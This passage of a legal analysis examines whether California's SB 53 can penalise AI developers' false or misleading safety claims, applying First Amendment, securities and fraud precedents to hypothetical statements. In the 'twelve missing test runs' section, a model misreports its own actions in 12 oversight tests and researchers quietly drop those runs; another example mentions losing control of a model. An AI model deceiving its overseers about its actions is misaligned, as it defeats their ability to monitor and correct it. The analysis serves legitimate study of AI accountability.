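Statement E would normally receive full protection as science, but a developer can lose that protection by using the paper to sell its model. *Washington Legal Foundation v. Friedman* (1998) concerned drug companies that wanted to send doctors journal articles about unapproved uses of their drugs. A federal district court in Washington agreed that the First Amendment fully protects scientific articles, but treated a manufacturer's distribution of them to promote its drugs as commercial speech. An appeals court later vacated the constitutional ruling after the government narrowed its position,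 but the distinction still makes sense. Researchers who post a paper reporting no evidence that a model deceives its overseers are contributing to science, but if the sales team emails that paper to a bank considering the model, California can argue that the company has adopted the finding as a product claim.

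## What makes a statement false, misleading or material

Even where the First Amendment lets California regulate a safety claim, the state must prove that the claim was "materially false or misleading". Most of the case law on those words comes from libel, securities and fraud suits. Some rulings interpret the First Amendment, so they bind California. Others interpret particular statutes, and a court would borrow from them mainly because SB 53 uses similar words without defining them.

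### Opinions that assert facts

After a brawl at a high school wrestling match in Ohio in 1974, the state athletic association held a hearing at which the home team's coach, Michael Milkovich, testified. The association punished the team, but a court overturned the punishment. A sports columnist who had attended both the match and the hearing then wrote that anyone at the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich had lied under oath. Milkovich sued for libel. The Ohio courts eventually treated the column as protected opinion, partly because it ran on the sports page under the caption "TD Says".

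The Supreme Court then allowed the suit to proceed, by seven votes to two, in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). Chief Justice William Rehnquist saw no need for a separate constitutional privilege for opinions. A speaker who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies knowledge of facts that show Jones lied, and the words "in my opinion" don't remove that implication. Under the First Amendment, the test is instead whether a statement on a public matter can be proved false. Nobody can prove or disprove that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting Marx and Lenin. But a court could check whether Milkovich had lied by comparing his testimony at the hearing and at the later trial.

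The Court left open whether this rule protects speakers outside the press. A developer would argue that it needs the protection at least as much when its opponent is the state, and a court would probably agree.

In a footnote, Rehnquist observed that "I think Jones lied" can be false either because Jones told the truth or because the speaker does not think Jones lied. Libel law addresses the first kind of falsehood, because that is what hurts Jones. When a chief executive makes a statement about AI risk, by contrast, the public may care a great deal about what the executive really believes, because the company knows more than anyone else about its own models.

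### Three ways for an opinion to mislead

A speaker's beliefs and the reasons for them matter more in securities law. In 2005, Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing home residents, told buyers of its shares that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong.

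An opinion can still create liability in three ways. The speaker may not hold it. It may contain a false fact, as when a company says it believes its televisions are the sharpest available because it uses a patented technology, but has no such patent. Or the speaker may leave out facts about the opinion's basis that would surprise a reasonable listener. For example, a company that calls its conduct lawful implies that it has looked into the matter, so it may mislead investors if it never asked a lawyer or if it knew that the government disagreed.

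Omnicare argued that sincerity should be a complete defense to a claim about omissions. The ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's reply that this argument had "more than a kernel of truth" but that Omnicare ignored what a listener may infer about how the speaker formed the opinion. Kagan added that an opinion is not misleading merely because the company knew "some fact cutting the other way." For example, a company does not have to mention one junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior lawyers approved.

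*Omnicare* interprets a ban on untrue statements of material fact, whereas SB 53 bans a false or misleading "statement". SB 53's text therefore does not require California to show that an estimate of risk is a fact. *Milkovich* probably does require a similar showing outside commercial speech. A court could reconcile SB 53 with *Milkovich* by asking the state to identify a provable fact that the estimate implied.

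### What would make "one in a thousand" misleading?

Statement C is the chief executive's claim in an interview that "the chance of a catastrophe from our models is below one in a thousand." Events will not settle whether it was right. If the true annual chance is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, a year without a catastrophe is likely in both cases (99.9% against 90%), so it favors the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.1. A catastrophe would favor the higher figure by 100 to 1, which is strong evidence but not proof. The executive also did not specify a period, and a chance below one in a thousand per year is a very different claim from one below one in a thousand per century.

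California would therefore have to look inside the company. Different discoveries would have different effects.

| What investigators find | Likely effect on Statement C |
|---|---|
| An email in which the executive puts the chance at 1 in 20 | Misleading about what the executive believed |
| No one at the company had ever tried to estimate the chance | Misleading if the interview implied that someone had |
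| A report to the executive from the company's risk team gave 1 in 50 | Probably misleading, unless the executive mentioned the disagreement |
| The figure came from a study of biological weapons alone | Misleading about what the figure covers |
| One risk researcher out of ten thought the chance was much higher | Not misleading for that reason alone |
| A catastrophe occurred a year later | Not enough without other evidence |

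An email showing that an executive did not believe the company's stated estimate of catastrophic risk may not be enough to establish liability, even if it looks like the best evidence. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a securities case about directors who had called a merger price fair, the Supreme Court held that disbelief alone does not create liability and that the statement must also have been false or misleading about its subject. The Ninth Circuit applied a similar rule in *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017), requiring investors who challenge an opinion as insincere to show that it was also objectively untrue. If nobody can establish the real chance of a catastrophe, a developer could admit that its executive did not believe the estimate and still deny that it was wrong.

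The state's best answer is to rely on the company's analysis as well as the executive's private view. Whether a risk team produced an estimate, what figure it reached and whether the executive read it are provable facts. The third row of the table is therefore a safer basis for a case than the first, and the two together would make a strong one.

Even good records can leave room for argument. Suppose nine of the ten risk researchers put the chance at 1 in 2,000, and the tenth puts it at 1 in 50. Their median estimate, 1 in 2,000, supports the executive, but their average, about 1 in 400, does not. Statisticians disagree about how to combine such estimates, and nothing in *Omnicare* suggests that an executive must use the more alarming method. But an executive who told the interviewer that "our researchers agree" would have made a false statement of fact.

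The setting also matters. Kagan relied partly on the formality of the document containing Omnicare's opinion, because investors do not expect offhand judgments there. People expect less from an interview answer. An executive who said "this is a guess, and we have not modeled it" would be unlikely to mislead a listener.

### Conclusions in a scientific dispute

Developers may also argue that AI risk is an unsettled scientific question, and that courts should leave such questions to scientists. Their best authority is a case about surfactant, a substance given to premature babies to help their lungs fill with air. ONY and Chiesi sold competing versions. Chiesi paid for a study, and its authors reported in a leading journal in 2011 that babies treated with ONY's product were 49.6% more likely to die than babies treated with Chiesi's. ONY sued Chiesi, Chiesi's American distributor, the study's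 authors and others for false advertising.

ONY's main complaint was that the article left out how long the babies stayed in the hospital. Its authors had presented those figures at a conference in 2007, and ONY alleged that including them would have shown that Chiesi's patients were healthier to begin with. One of the journal's two reviewers had opposed publication, and its editor broke the tie. The Second Circuit nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the suit in *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc* (Lynch, 2013). Judge Gerard Lynch accepted that scientific conclusions can in principle be verified, but thought they were "more closely akin to matters of opinion" while scientists still dispute them. He reasoned that judges are "ill-equipped" to referee such disputes, and that other researchers can challenge a weak paper by criticizing its design or repeating the experiment. ONY's own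 officers had written letters to the journal, which eventually published several of them.

This protection applies only if the data are not fraudulent, the authors describe their data and methods accurately, and the scientific disagreement is genuine. Lynch added that ONY's case was especially weak because the authors had disclosed their links to Chiesi and admitted that differences in dosage might explain the result. Chiesi's use of the article in its marketing was also lawful, but only because ONY had not alleged that the marketing distorted the findings.

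Other courts have not settled how far the rule extends. *Disputed scientific conclusions not actionable under Lanham Act* (Tushnet, 2013) asked whether the rule covered only claims made to specialized audiences. The Third Circuit followed *ONY* in *Pacira BioSciences v. American Society of Anesthesiologists* (2023), which also concerned articles in a medical journal. But in *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), the Fifth Circuit refused to extend the rule to sales materials that used a scientific paper to claim that a rival's plastic could release chemicals that act like estrogen. The court reasoned that a company should not escape liability for misleading customers by pointing out that scientists disagree. *Fifth Circuit Clarifies the Law on False Advertising Involving "Scientific Debates"* (Morrison) supports *ONY*'s central holding but considers its language too sweeping. DMLP's *Distinguishing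 Fact from Opinion* objects that *ONY* blurred an already uncertain line between fact and opinion.

*ONY* offers Statement C less protection than its unsettled subject might suggest, because the statement is a number given in an interview without data or a method. A published assessment would have a stronger claim to protection. For example, the company might estimate a 1 in 10 chance that a serious attacker gets access to the model and a 1 in 100 chance that the attacker then succeeds, for a combined chance of 1 in 1,000. Outsiders could dispute either estimate, and a court should let them do so without deciding who is right. But *ONY* would not protect the company if it had invented the test results behind the second estimate.

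The rule also depends on other scientists being able to check the work. They could examine an approved drug independently of its manufacturer, but they usually cannot examine an unreleased model. A developer may also publish its research without peer review. California could argue that in these circumstances *ONY* should protect only papers that give outsiders enough information to form their own view.

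A developer could argue that all this makes the clause too vague to obey. A law violates due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. Courts demand more precision when a law restricts speech. The Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that they are more lenient when a law regulates businesses or imposes only civil penalties. SB 53 restricts speech, but it also regulates businesses and imposes only civil penalties. The developer would point out that the clause has no exception for opinions, and that an honest scientist could not be sure when a forecast became a violation.

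California would reply that a court can read *Milkovich* and *Omnicare* into the clause. Companies that sell shares have worked under *Omnicare* for more than a decade. Under that reading, a developer may make any forecast it believes, as long as it does not misstate or conceal how it reached the forecast. That rule is workable in a published report but harder to follow in a live interview, where nobody can list every assumption.

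### True statements that deceive

Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a Chicago bank in 2011, then another $20,000 and $89,000. After the bank failed, a company collecting its loans for the federal government sent him a bill for about $269,000, including interest. Thompson disputed the amount by telephone and said he thought he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him of making false statements to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. He argued that his words were literally true because he had borrowed $110,000 before borrowing more.

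The lower courts upheld Thompson's conviction because his statements were at least misleading. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning because the statute covers only false statements, and a misleading statement can be true. The government agreed at oral argument that a surgeon who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" without adding that 99 of the patients died would be making a true but misleading statement. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Thompson's statements were false in context.

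Chief Justice John Roberts noted in *Thompson* that many other laws name both "false" and "misleading". SB 53 does too, so under the reasoning in *Thompson*, "misleading" must cover something that "false" does not. A developer therefore cannot defend itself just by proving that its words were literally true. Statement D, "We have never lost control of a model in testing", could be literally true and still mislead the committee if the company lost control of a model while its own engineers were using it for routine work.

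That breadth creates a constitutional difficulty because *Alvarez* concerned a lie, and the justices who thought falsehoods had little value were not discussing true statements. Still, courts sometimes allow liability for creating a false impression without false words. In *Solano v. Playgirl* (2002), the Ninth Circuit let an actor sue over a magazine cover that allegedly implied he posed nude inside, but it required proof that the editors knew they were creating a false impression or were reckless about it. A court might apply the word "misleading" to noncommercial speech only with a similar requirement.

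The line between "false" and "misleading" is also unclear. In a concurring opinion in *Thompson*, Justice Samuel Alito described a child who has eaten all 12 cookies on a plate. When asked whether she ate them all, she answers "I ate three." Alito wrote that this answer is false in context because it implies that she ate only three. He saw "no clear line" between statements that are false in context and statements that are merely misleading. This uncertainty matters less under SB 53, because either kind of statement can violate the clause. It is harder to distinguish a misleading statement from one that is only incomplete.

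### Silence, half-truths and redactions

The Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) helps draw that line. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 an international body adopted a rule limiting the sulfur in ships' fuel to 0.5% from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its stock fell about 41%. An investor sued, claiming securities rules had required the company to disclose the threat.

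The Court unanimously held that the investor could not sue over silence alone under Rule 10b-5(b), the main federal rule against securities fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he "had dessert". The second child has told a half-truth, and the rule covers half-truths because what they leave out makes them misleading. A seller who mentions two roads that may be built near a property, but not a third that may cut through it, also tells a half-truth.

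SB 53 does not mention omissions, so its false-statement clause should exclude pure silence. The clause should still cover half-truths, because a half-truth is itself a misleading statement. A developer might argue that the legislature left out half-truths too, since Rule 10b-5(b) expressly refers to omitted facts and SB 53 does not, but that seems wrong.

Silence does not become misleading just because the law required the company to speak. Suppose a large developer's transparency report leaves out the results of an assessment that the act requires it to summarize. California could argue that informed readers know about the requirement and will take the silence to mean there was nothing to report. The investor made nearly the same argument in *Macquarie*, and the Court rejected it because accepting it would turn a rule against deception into a rule about disclosure. California can still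 enforce the disclosure requirement, but it should not be able to treat every omission as a false statement. If the company described the report as a full account of its assessments, however, the omission would make that description misleading.

Redactions need separate treatment because SB 53 allows them. According to the California Legislature's text, a developer may remove information from a required document when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. A proper redaction should not mislead anyone, because readers can see from the marked gap that something is missing.

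A company could still misuse its power to redact. For example, a system card might report that a model passed nine safety tests and black out a tenth result as "proprietary methods". If the hidden result is a failure, the label itself is deceptive. The Attorney General could compare the card with the unredacted copy. The redaction rule does not cover interviews or voluntary research papers, but a company may also leave trade secrets out of those if what remains is not misleading.

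The vagueness argument is stronger for "misleading" than for "false", since every statement leaves something out. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide when a half-truth misleads. California can answer that securities and consumer protection laws have used the word "misleading" for generations, and that courts decide its meaning by asking what a reasonable reader would conclude. But statements covered by those laws usually have an identifiable audience of investors or customers, while engineers, journalists and lawmakers may all read the same system card and draw different conclusions. The problem gets worse when a company's own commitments are ambiguous, as in the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. A court could reduce the uncertainty by requiring the state to say exactly what false impression a statement gave, and to whom.

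### Twelve missing test runs

Statement E appears in a research paper: "We found no evidence that the model deceives its overseers." Suppose the researchers ran 1,000 tests that gave the model a chance to hide its actions. In 12 of them, the model's account of what it did not match the computer logs. The researchers excluded those 12 tests under a rule that the paper does not mention, and saw nothing suspicious in the other 988.

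The 12 runs change the result considerably. If the runs were independent, a reader who saw no deception in 988 of them could conclude with 95% confidence that the model deceives its overseers in less than about 0.3% of such tests. If all 12 were real deceptions, the best estimate would be 1.2%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.6% to 2.1%, and the paper would lead its readers to rule out every rate in that range.

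Whether the sentence is false depends on whether the 12 runs count as "evidence". The developer could say the runs were only odd results that needed explaining. California could respond that evidence can be weak or have an innocent explanation and still be evidence. A simpler argument for the state would be that the sentence was misleading, because readers would assume the developer had left out no relevant result.

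Whether the paper misleads would then depend on why the runs were excluded. Suppose the researchers had decided before testing to discard any run in which the logging software failed, and engineers later confirmed that it had failed in all 12. Leaving the rule out of the paper would be poor scientific practice, but the paper's conclusion would not mislead, because the mismatches would not be evidence about the model. The case would be very different if the researchers wrote a rule after seeing the 12 results, to exclude runs in which the model "seemed confused". Confusion might be the right explanation, but readers should have had the chance to judge it.

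The wording around the number also matters. "We analyzed 1,000 runs" would be false, while "We analyzed 988 runs" would be true but misleading, like Thompson's "$110,000." "We excluded 12 runs with mismatched logs, for the reasons given in the appendix" would give other researchers what they need to disagree. *ONY* should protect that version even if most experts thought the exclusion was a mistake.

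The developer would compare its 12 runs to the hospital-stay figures missing from the surfactant article. The comparison has some force because ONY also alleged that the authors had hidden data that would have changed the reader's view. But those authors had already presented the figures at a conference, and ONY did not persuade the court that they had misdescribed the data they did use. A reader of Statement E could not know that the 12 runs existed. Lynch treated falsified data differently because even experts could not easily detect the fraud, and a secret exclusion is similarly hard to detect. *Harkonen*, the case about a drug company's selective press release, also shows that a scientific setting does not excuse deliberate deception.

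### When a falsehood matters

California would still have to show that the missing runs were material. The usual test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had to tell shareholders before they voted on its sale. The Supreme Court required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Put another way, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a lower court's test, which covered any fact a shareholder might consider important, because it thought this would lead companies to bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information".

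Twelve runs could satisfy that test without proving anything about the model. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a company had received reports of more than ten people who lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy. It argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed, since doctors and regulators often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant. It added that such reports are not always material, and that their source, content and context matter. For the 12 runs, relevant context would include how serious the concealment was and whether it recurred in repeated tests.

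Fraud law treats materiality similarly. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor won work on a bridge and a train station in Philadelphia by promising to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed along invoices for a fee. The contractor did the painting well and made a gross profit of more than $20 million. The Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions without requiring an intended financial loss.

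Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained that materiality separates "everyday misstatements from actionable fraud". It concerns the falsehood's likely effect on the recipient's behavior. Under the traditional test, a misstatement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the speaker knew or should have known that this particular recipient would. The government proposed a stricter test, requiring that a misstatement go to the essence of the bargain. The Court did not choose between them because the defendants had not disputed materiality.

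Justice Clarence Thomas joined the opinion but doubted that the contractor's lie was material. He noted that the two contracts ran to more than a thousand pages and contained many conditions. He also cited the Court's earlier example of a government health contract that requires American-made staplers. A contractor that uses foreign staplers has broken the contract, but the breach may not matter to the government's decision to pay. If the government regularly pays despite knowing about such violations, that is strong evidence that they are immaterial.

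This reasoning is especially useful for Statement B, "Before release we completed every safeguard test our framework requires." Suppose the framework requires 100 tests and the developer skipped one. If that test was a duplicate check of its report's formatting, the statement is false but hardly material. The statement is material if the developer skipped the only test of whether the model can help an amateur make a pathogen, even though it completed 99% of the tests in both cases. If California officials had known for a year that developers were skipping a certain test and had done nothing, a developer could cite their inaction as evidence that the test did not matter.

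### A tiny chance of an enormous loss

Securities law has a special test for whether information about an event that may never happen is material. In 1977 and 1978, Basic Incorporated publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who sold before the merger sued. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether such talks are material depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude in light of the company's activities as a whole. If a merger has a 30% chance of happening and would raise the price of a $20 share by $10, the talks are worth roughly $3 a share to an investor, and most people would want to know about them before selling.

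The method works less well for AI catastrophes because the result depends heavily on whose loss is counted. A shareholder cannot lose more than the value of the shares, while the loss to society has no comparable limit. The following table multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by three possible losses: the complete loss of a $10,000 shareholding, $1 billion in damage (which a catastrophe must exceed to meet SB 53's property threshold), and a $10 trillion disaster.

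| Chance of the event | $10,000 shareholding | $1 billion in damage | $10 trillion in damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $1 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 cent | $1,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 cent | $1 | $10,000 |

For the shareholder, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything is an expected loss of only 0.1% of the investment, which many investors would ignore. For society, a one-in-a-million chance of the largest disaster is an expected loss of $10 million. If a developer put the chance at 1 in a million when its best estimate was 2 in a million, it would understate the expected loss by $10 million, and the error would look material under the formula. But no one can measure the risk of an unprecedented event that precisely. Taken literally, the formula would let someone make almost any misstatement material by imagining a sufficiently terrible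 outcome.

A court should therefore use *Basic* cautiously. The Supreme Court offered the formula as a way to apply *TSC*'s test, which still depends on what a reasonable person would consider important. It also said that materiality depends on the facts. A probability that nobody can estimate is a poor starting point. In most cases, a court would do better to consider whether the developer misreported something concrete, such as a failed test or a loss of control, and whether that fact would have changed what people thought or did.

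The formula can still be useful when the difference is large. If Statement C said "below one in a thousand" while the company's own risk report said 1 in 50, the stated risk was less than a twentieth of the internal estimate. For a $1 billion loss, the expected loss would be less than $1 million at the stated risk and $20 million at the internal estimate. A court could conclude that the report would have mattered to people who heard the interview without believing either figure.

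### Buyers, regulators or the public?

The legislature did not specify whose decisions count. The choice could determine the outcome of a case.

Buyers are the most familiar audience in advertising law. A company that wants a model to summarize meetings may not care about 12 suspicious runs in 1,000, but a bank that plans to give the model control of customer accounts almost certainly would. If only buyers count, the clause covers fewer statements and is easier to defend as a regulation of commerce. But as with Statement A, most of the people in danger are not buyers, so this reading could exclude some of the most serious lies about catastrophic risk.

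Regulators and lawmakers fit the act's purpose better. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and others describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, because officials risk mistakes whether they act too soon or too late. Officials deciding whether to require more testing would probably want to know about the 12 runs. But this reading is harder for California to defend in a First Amendment case, because it makes a statement punishable for its likely effect on public policy, which is close to punishing political speech.

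The public is the broadest audience and the hardest to use as a standard for materiality, because almost any claim about the risk of mass death might seem important to a reasonable citizen. If so, the materiality requirement would exclude little beyond trivial errors and lose much of the value that Justice Stephen Breyer saw in such a requirement in *Alvarez*.

The Supreme Court has previously used a law's purpose to decide whose response determines whether a falsehood is material. In *Air Wisconsin v. Hoeper* (2014), an airline manager told the Transportation Security Administration that a pilot might be armed and that the airline was concerned about his mental stability. The pilot had lost his temper after a failed simulator test and was authorized to carry a gun. Federal law protects airlines that report threats unless they knowingly or recklessly make a false report. The Court held that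 airlines lose this protection only if the report is materially false, meaning that the falsehood would have affected a reasonable security officer's response. It found that a more careful account would have led to much the same response, so the airline was not liable.

A California court following *Hoeper* might treat policymakers as the audience for every statement, since the act aims to inform them. A more sensible reading would consider the people the developer was addressing. Statement A would then be material if it would influence a reasonable buyer, and Statement D if it would influence a reasonable legislator. For Statement E, the relevant person would usually be a researcher in the field, who would want to know about the excluded runs. A system card has several audiences, and the state could rely on any of them if it explained which one and why.

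A developer could argue that these competing readings show the clause is vague, because developers cannot predict whether a sentence is important without knowing to whom. California could partly answer with *Kousisis*. The defendants there complained that broad fraud liability would deprive people of fair notice, and the Court answered that the "demanding" materiality requirement greatly narrows which misstatements can be punished. It added that the standard is objective, so a speaker does not have to guess one listener's peculiar concerns. But fraud also requires an intent to deceive and SB 53 does not, so materiality alone cannot give a developer the same warning.

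## What the speaker must have known, and who must prove it

A developer can make a materially false safety claim without anyone at the company meaning to deceive. An engineer may mislabel a result, or an executive may repeat a claim that is no longer true. SB 53 lets California fine the company in some of these cases. Whether the First Amendment allows the fine depends on how much fault the state must prove, and that standard varies with the kind of speech.

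### The ladder of fault

Suppose a company announces that its model cannot carry out a certain cyberattack, but the model did so in one of the company's own tests. The law could require any of four levels of fault before punishing the company.

| Level of fault | What must be true of the speaker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing | A contractor had falsified the test result, and nobody could have noticed |
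| Negligence | Was unaware of a substantial risk that the claim was false, but should have been aware | The writer relied on memory and never opened the test report |
| Recklessness | Knew of a substantial risk that the claim was false, and made it anyway | A colleague warned that the result might have changed, and the writer did not check |
| Knowledge | Was practically certain that the claim was false | The writer had read the report |

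These definitions adapt the ones in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats. The widest gap is between negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person would have realized, and recklessness, which depends on what the speaker actually suspected. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a libel case, the Court held that a speaker is reckless only if they had serious doubts about the statement's truth, so failing to investigate is not enough by itself.

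Courts sometimes protect people who carelessly say false things, even though a careless falsehood can do as much damage as a lie, because punishing them could silence people who are telling the truth. Justice Elena Kagan explained in *Counterman* that this silencing, which lawyers call a chilling effect, may happen because people are unsure where the legal line is, fear that a court will make a mistake, or want to avoid legal costs.

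Suppose a developer is 98% sure that a safety claim is true and would have to pay $1 million if it is false. Under strict liability, making the claim costs the developer $20,000 on average, which may be more than it gains by answering a reporter's question. If 100 developers in that position stay silent, the public avoids about two false statements and loses about 98 true ones. A rule that requires recklessness removes most of the developer's risk of liability, because a 2% doubt is hardly serious.

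Kagan acknowledged that this protection can let some guilty speakers go unpunished, since the state often cannot prove what they were thinking. The protection also depends on assumptions about how people respond to legal risk. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) criticizes courts' understanding of chilling effects as "limited and narrow".

### From libel to threats

In March 1960, supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that described police action against civil rights protesters in Alabama. The ad contained some errors. It said the police had "ringed" a college campus, when they had only deployed near it, and that they had arrested King seven times, when it was four. L.B. Sullivan, the commissioner in charge of the Montgomery police, sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

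In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that public officials cannot recover damages for a false statement about their official conduct unless they prove "actual malice". This means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that the speaker bore ill will.

Alabama had allowed the newspaper to defend itself by proving that the advertisement was true. The Court thought this defense inadequate because critics might not say true things they believed if they doubted they could prove them in court. It also refused to treat civil liability as harmless, since the award was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel law and civil defendants have fewer procedural protections. California therefore cannot dismiss the issue just because SB 53's penalties are only civil. But $500,000 was a far greater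 threat to a newspaper in 1960 than $1 million is to a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Court allowed states to set a lower standard for suits by private people. A magazine had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a "Leninist" with a criminal record. The Court held that states may choose the standard of fault in such cases, so long as they do not impose strict liability, because private people have less access to the press to answer false statements and, unlike politicians, have not invited public attention. A state may let them recover for actual injury by proving negligence. To recover punitive damages, or damages that the law presumes without proof of loss, they must prove actual malice.

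*Counterman* extended the fault requirement to threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some imagining her death. Colorado convicted him by showing that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. Seven justices agreed that the First Amendment required proof that he had some awareness of how others could take his words, and five held that recklessness was enough. Writing for the majority, Kagan rejected a negligence standard.

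*Counterman* may be a better guide than *Sullivan* to misleading statements. In a typical libel case, the question is whether the speaker knew the facts. A developer that tells a half-truth usually knows the facts but may not realize that its statement gives a false impression, much as Counterman said he had not understood how his messages would come across. By analogy, the state would have to prove that the developer knew its words might mislead people and used them anyway.

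Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented. She argued that the Court had let governments regulate most kinds of unprotected speech under an objective standard, such as the negligence rule in *Gertz*. Thomas also called for reconsidering *Sullivan*, which he regarded as policy made by judges. If the Court abandoned *Sullivan*, California's position would improve considerably, but lower courts must follow that decision for now.

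### Why false advertising needs less fault

California's general deception laws do not require proof of intent to deceive. The state can enforce its Unfair Competition Law against a company that neither knew nor should have known that its advertising was misleading. The state's False Advertising Law covers statements that a business knows, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading.

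In her *Counterman* dissent, Barrett relied on Supreme Court decisions that let states ban misleading advertising whatever the advertiser intended. Kagan did not dispute those decisions but replied that they were a poor guide to threats. She reasoned that proof of the speaker's state of mind is required because of concern about chilling speech, and commercial speech is less vulnerable to that effect.

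This disagreement helps California with Statement A, the sales-page claim about biological weapons. Neither opinion suggests that the state must prove recklessness when a company makes a false claim to sell a product. SB 53's exemption for some honest mistakes probably gives advertisers more protection than the First Amendment requires, but it is much less certain to give a witness or a scientist enough.

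### What the exemption covers

SB 53's exemption requires a statement to be both made in good faith and reasonable. Good faith usually means that the speaker honestly believed the statement, so there are four possible cases, depending on whether the speaker believed it and whether it was reasonable.

| | Reasonable | Unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker believed it** | Exempt | Not exempt |
| **Speaker did not believe it** | Not exempt | Not exempt |

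The top right box causes most of the constitutional difficulty. A company can be fined because an executive made a false statement that he honestly believed but had no good reason to believe, which is close to liability for negligence. The bottom left box extends liability slightly further, to an executive who makes a statement he believes is false, although all the available evidence suggests it is true, and it turns out to be false. This will rarely happen, and punishing it raises less concern because the speaker was trying to deceive.

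The phrase "under the circumstances" allows a court to expect more care in some settings than in others. A reasonable executive may answer an unexpected question from memory, but should check a prepared statement with people who know the facts. A court should also judge the statement by the information available when the speaker made it. A failed test in June does not make an assurance given in May unreasonable, but leaving that assurance on the company's website in July may be unreasonable.

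### Can a state punish an unreasonable mistake?

A developer would argue that the exemption is too narrow for speech outside commerce. If Colorado must prove recklessness to punish a frightening message, California should have to prove at least as much to punish a mistaken contribution to a debate about AI. *Gertz* offers only limited support for a negligence standard. The Court accepted negligence because states have a strong interest in compensating injured people, and it said this interest "extends no further than compensation for actual injury". An SB 53 penalty compensates nobody, so it resembles punitive damages, for which *Gertz* requires knowledge or recklessness.

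California could reply that the libel rules protect people who talk about others, while a developer describing its own tests can ask its staff. Justice John Paul Stevens suggested in the Nike case that courts might presume a company knows the truth about itself. SB 53 also makes ignorance harder to excuse, because it requires a large developer's framework to describe internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its safety processes. A company that follows such practices should be able to find out whether it ran a test.

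The state could also distinguish SB 53's penalties from punitive damages. The Court distrusted punitive damages partly because juries had almost unlimited discretion over the amount, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty. And *Gertz* applied its negligence rule where a statement would warn a careful publisher that it could harm someone's reputation. A statement about catastrophic risk likewise gives a developer good reason to check it before making it.

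California's argument is strongest for Statement B, the claim in a system card that the company completed every required safeguard test. The claim is about the company's own conduct, and the company has time to check it. Even if a court did not consider the card commercial speech, it could reasonably treat the claim like a careless statement in an official filing.

The argument is weaker for Statements C, D and E. No one can look up the chance of catastrophe to check a chief executive's estimate. A scientist may check a result carefully and still miss a mistake that other researchers later consider obvious. Testimony concerns a company's own affairs, but it is also part of a debate about legislation, where the Court has been especially reluctant to punish honest error. A court would probably require at least recklessness for all three, although no decision has settled the standard for a company's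 noncommercial statements about itself.

### Ways to narrow the clause

A court that found the clause too broad would not have to strike it down entirely. It could let the state fine developers for unreasonable mistakes in commercial speech and required documents, but require proof of recklessness for other statements. This would preserve most of the law's practical value, and SB 53's severability section supports it. But developers would not find the recklessness standard in the law's text.

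Alternatively, a court could interpret "unreasonable" to mean something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as ignoring obvious signs that a statement was false. That would bring the clause close to recklessness without reaching it. Reading "and" as "or" would protect every honest speaker, but it would be hard to justify, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described both conditions as necessary and because that reading would also protect a company that spoke reasonably while trying to deceive.

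State courts have more freedom than federal courts to adopt such readings. In *Kopp v. Fair Political Practices Commission* (1995), the California Supreme Court said that courts may rewrite a statute to save it if the rewrite clearly fits the legislature's aims. A federal court can narrow a state law only if the law's text readily allows it. If the exemption's meaning would decide an appeal, the Ninth Circuit could ask the California Supreme Court to interpret the exemption.

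New York's courts would have more trouble reading a knowledge requirement into their version of the clause, because the legislature removed the word "knowingly" from it. That change lowered the required fault from the highest level to something near negligence. A court could still hold that the Constitution requires at least recklessness.

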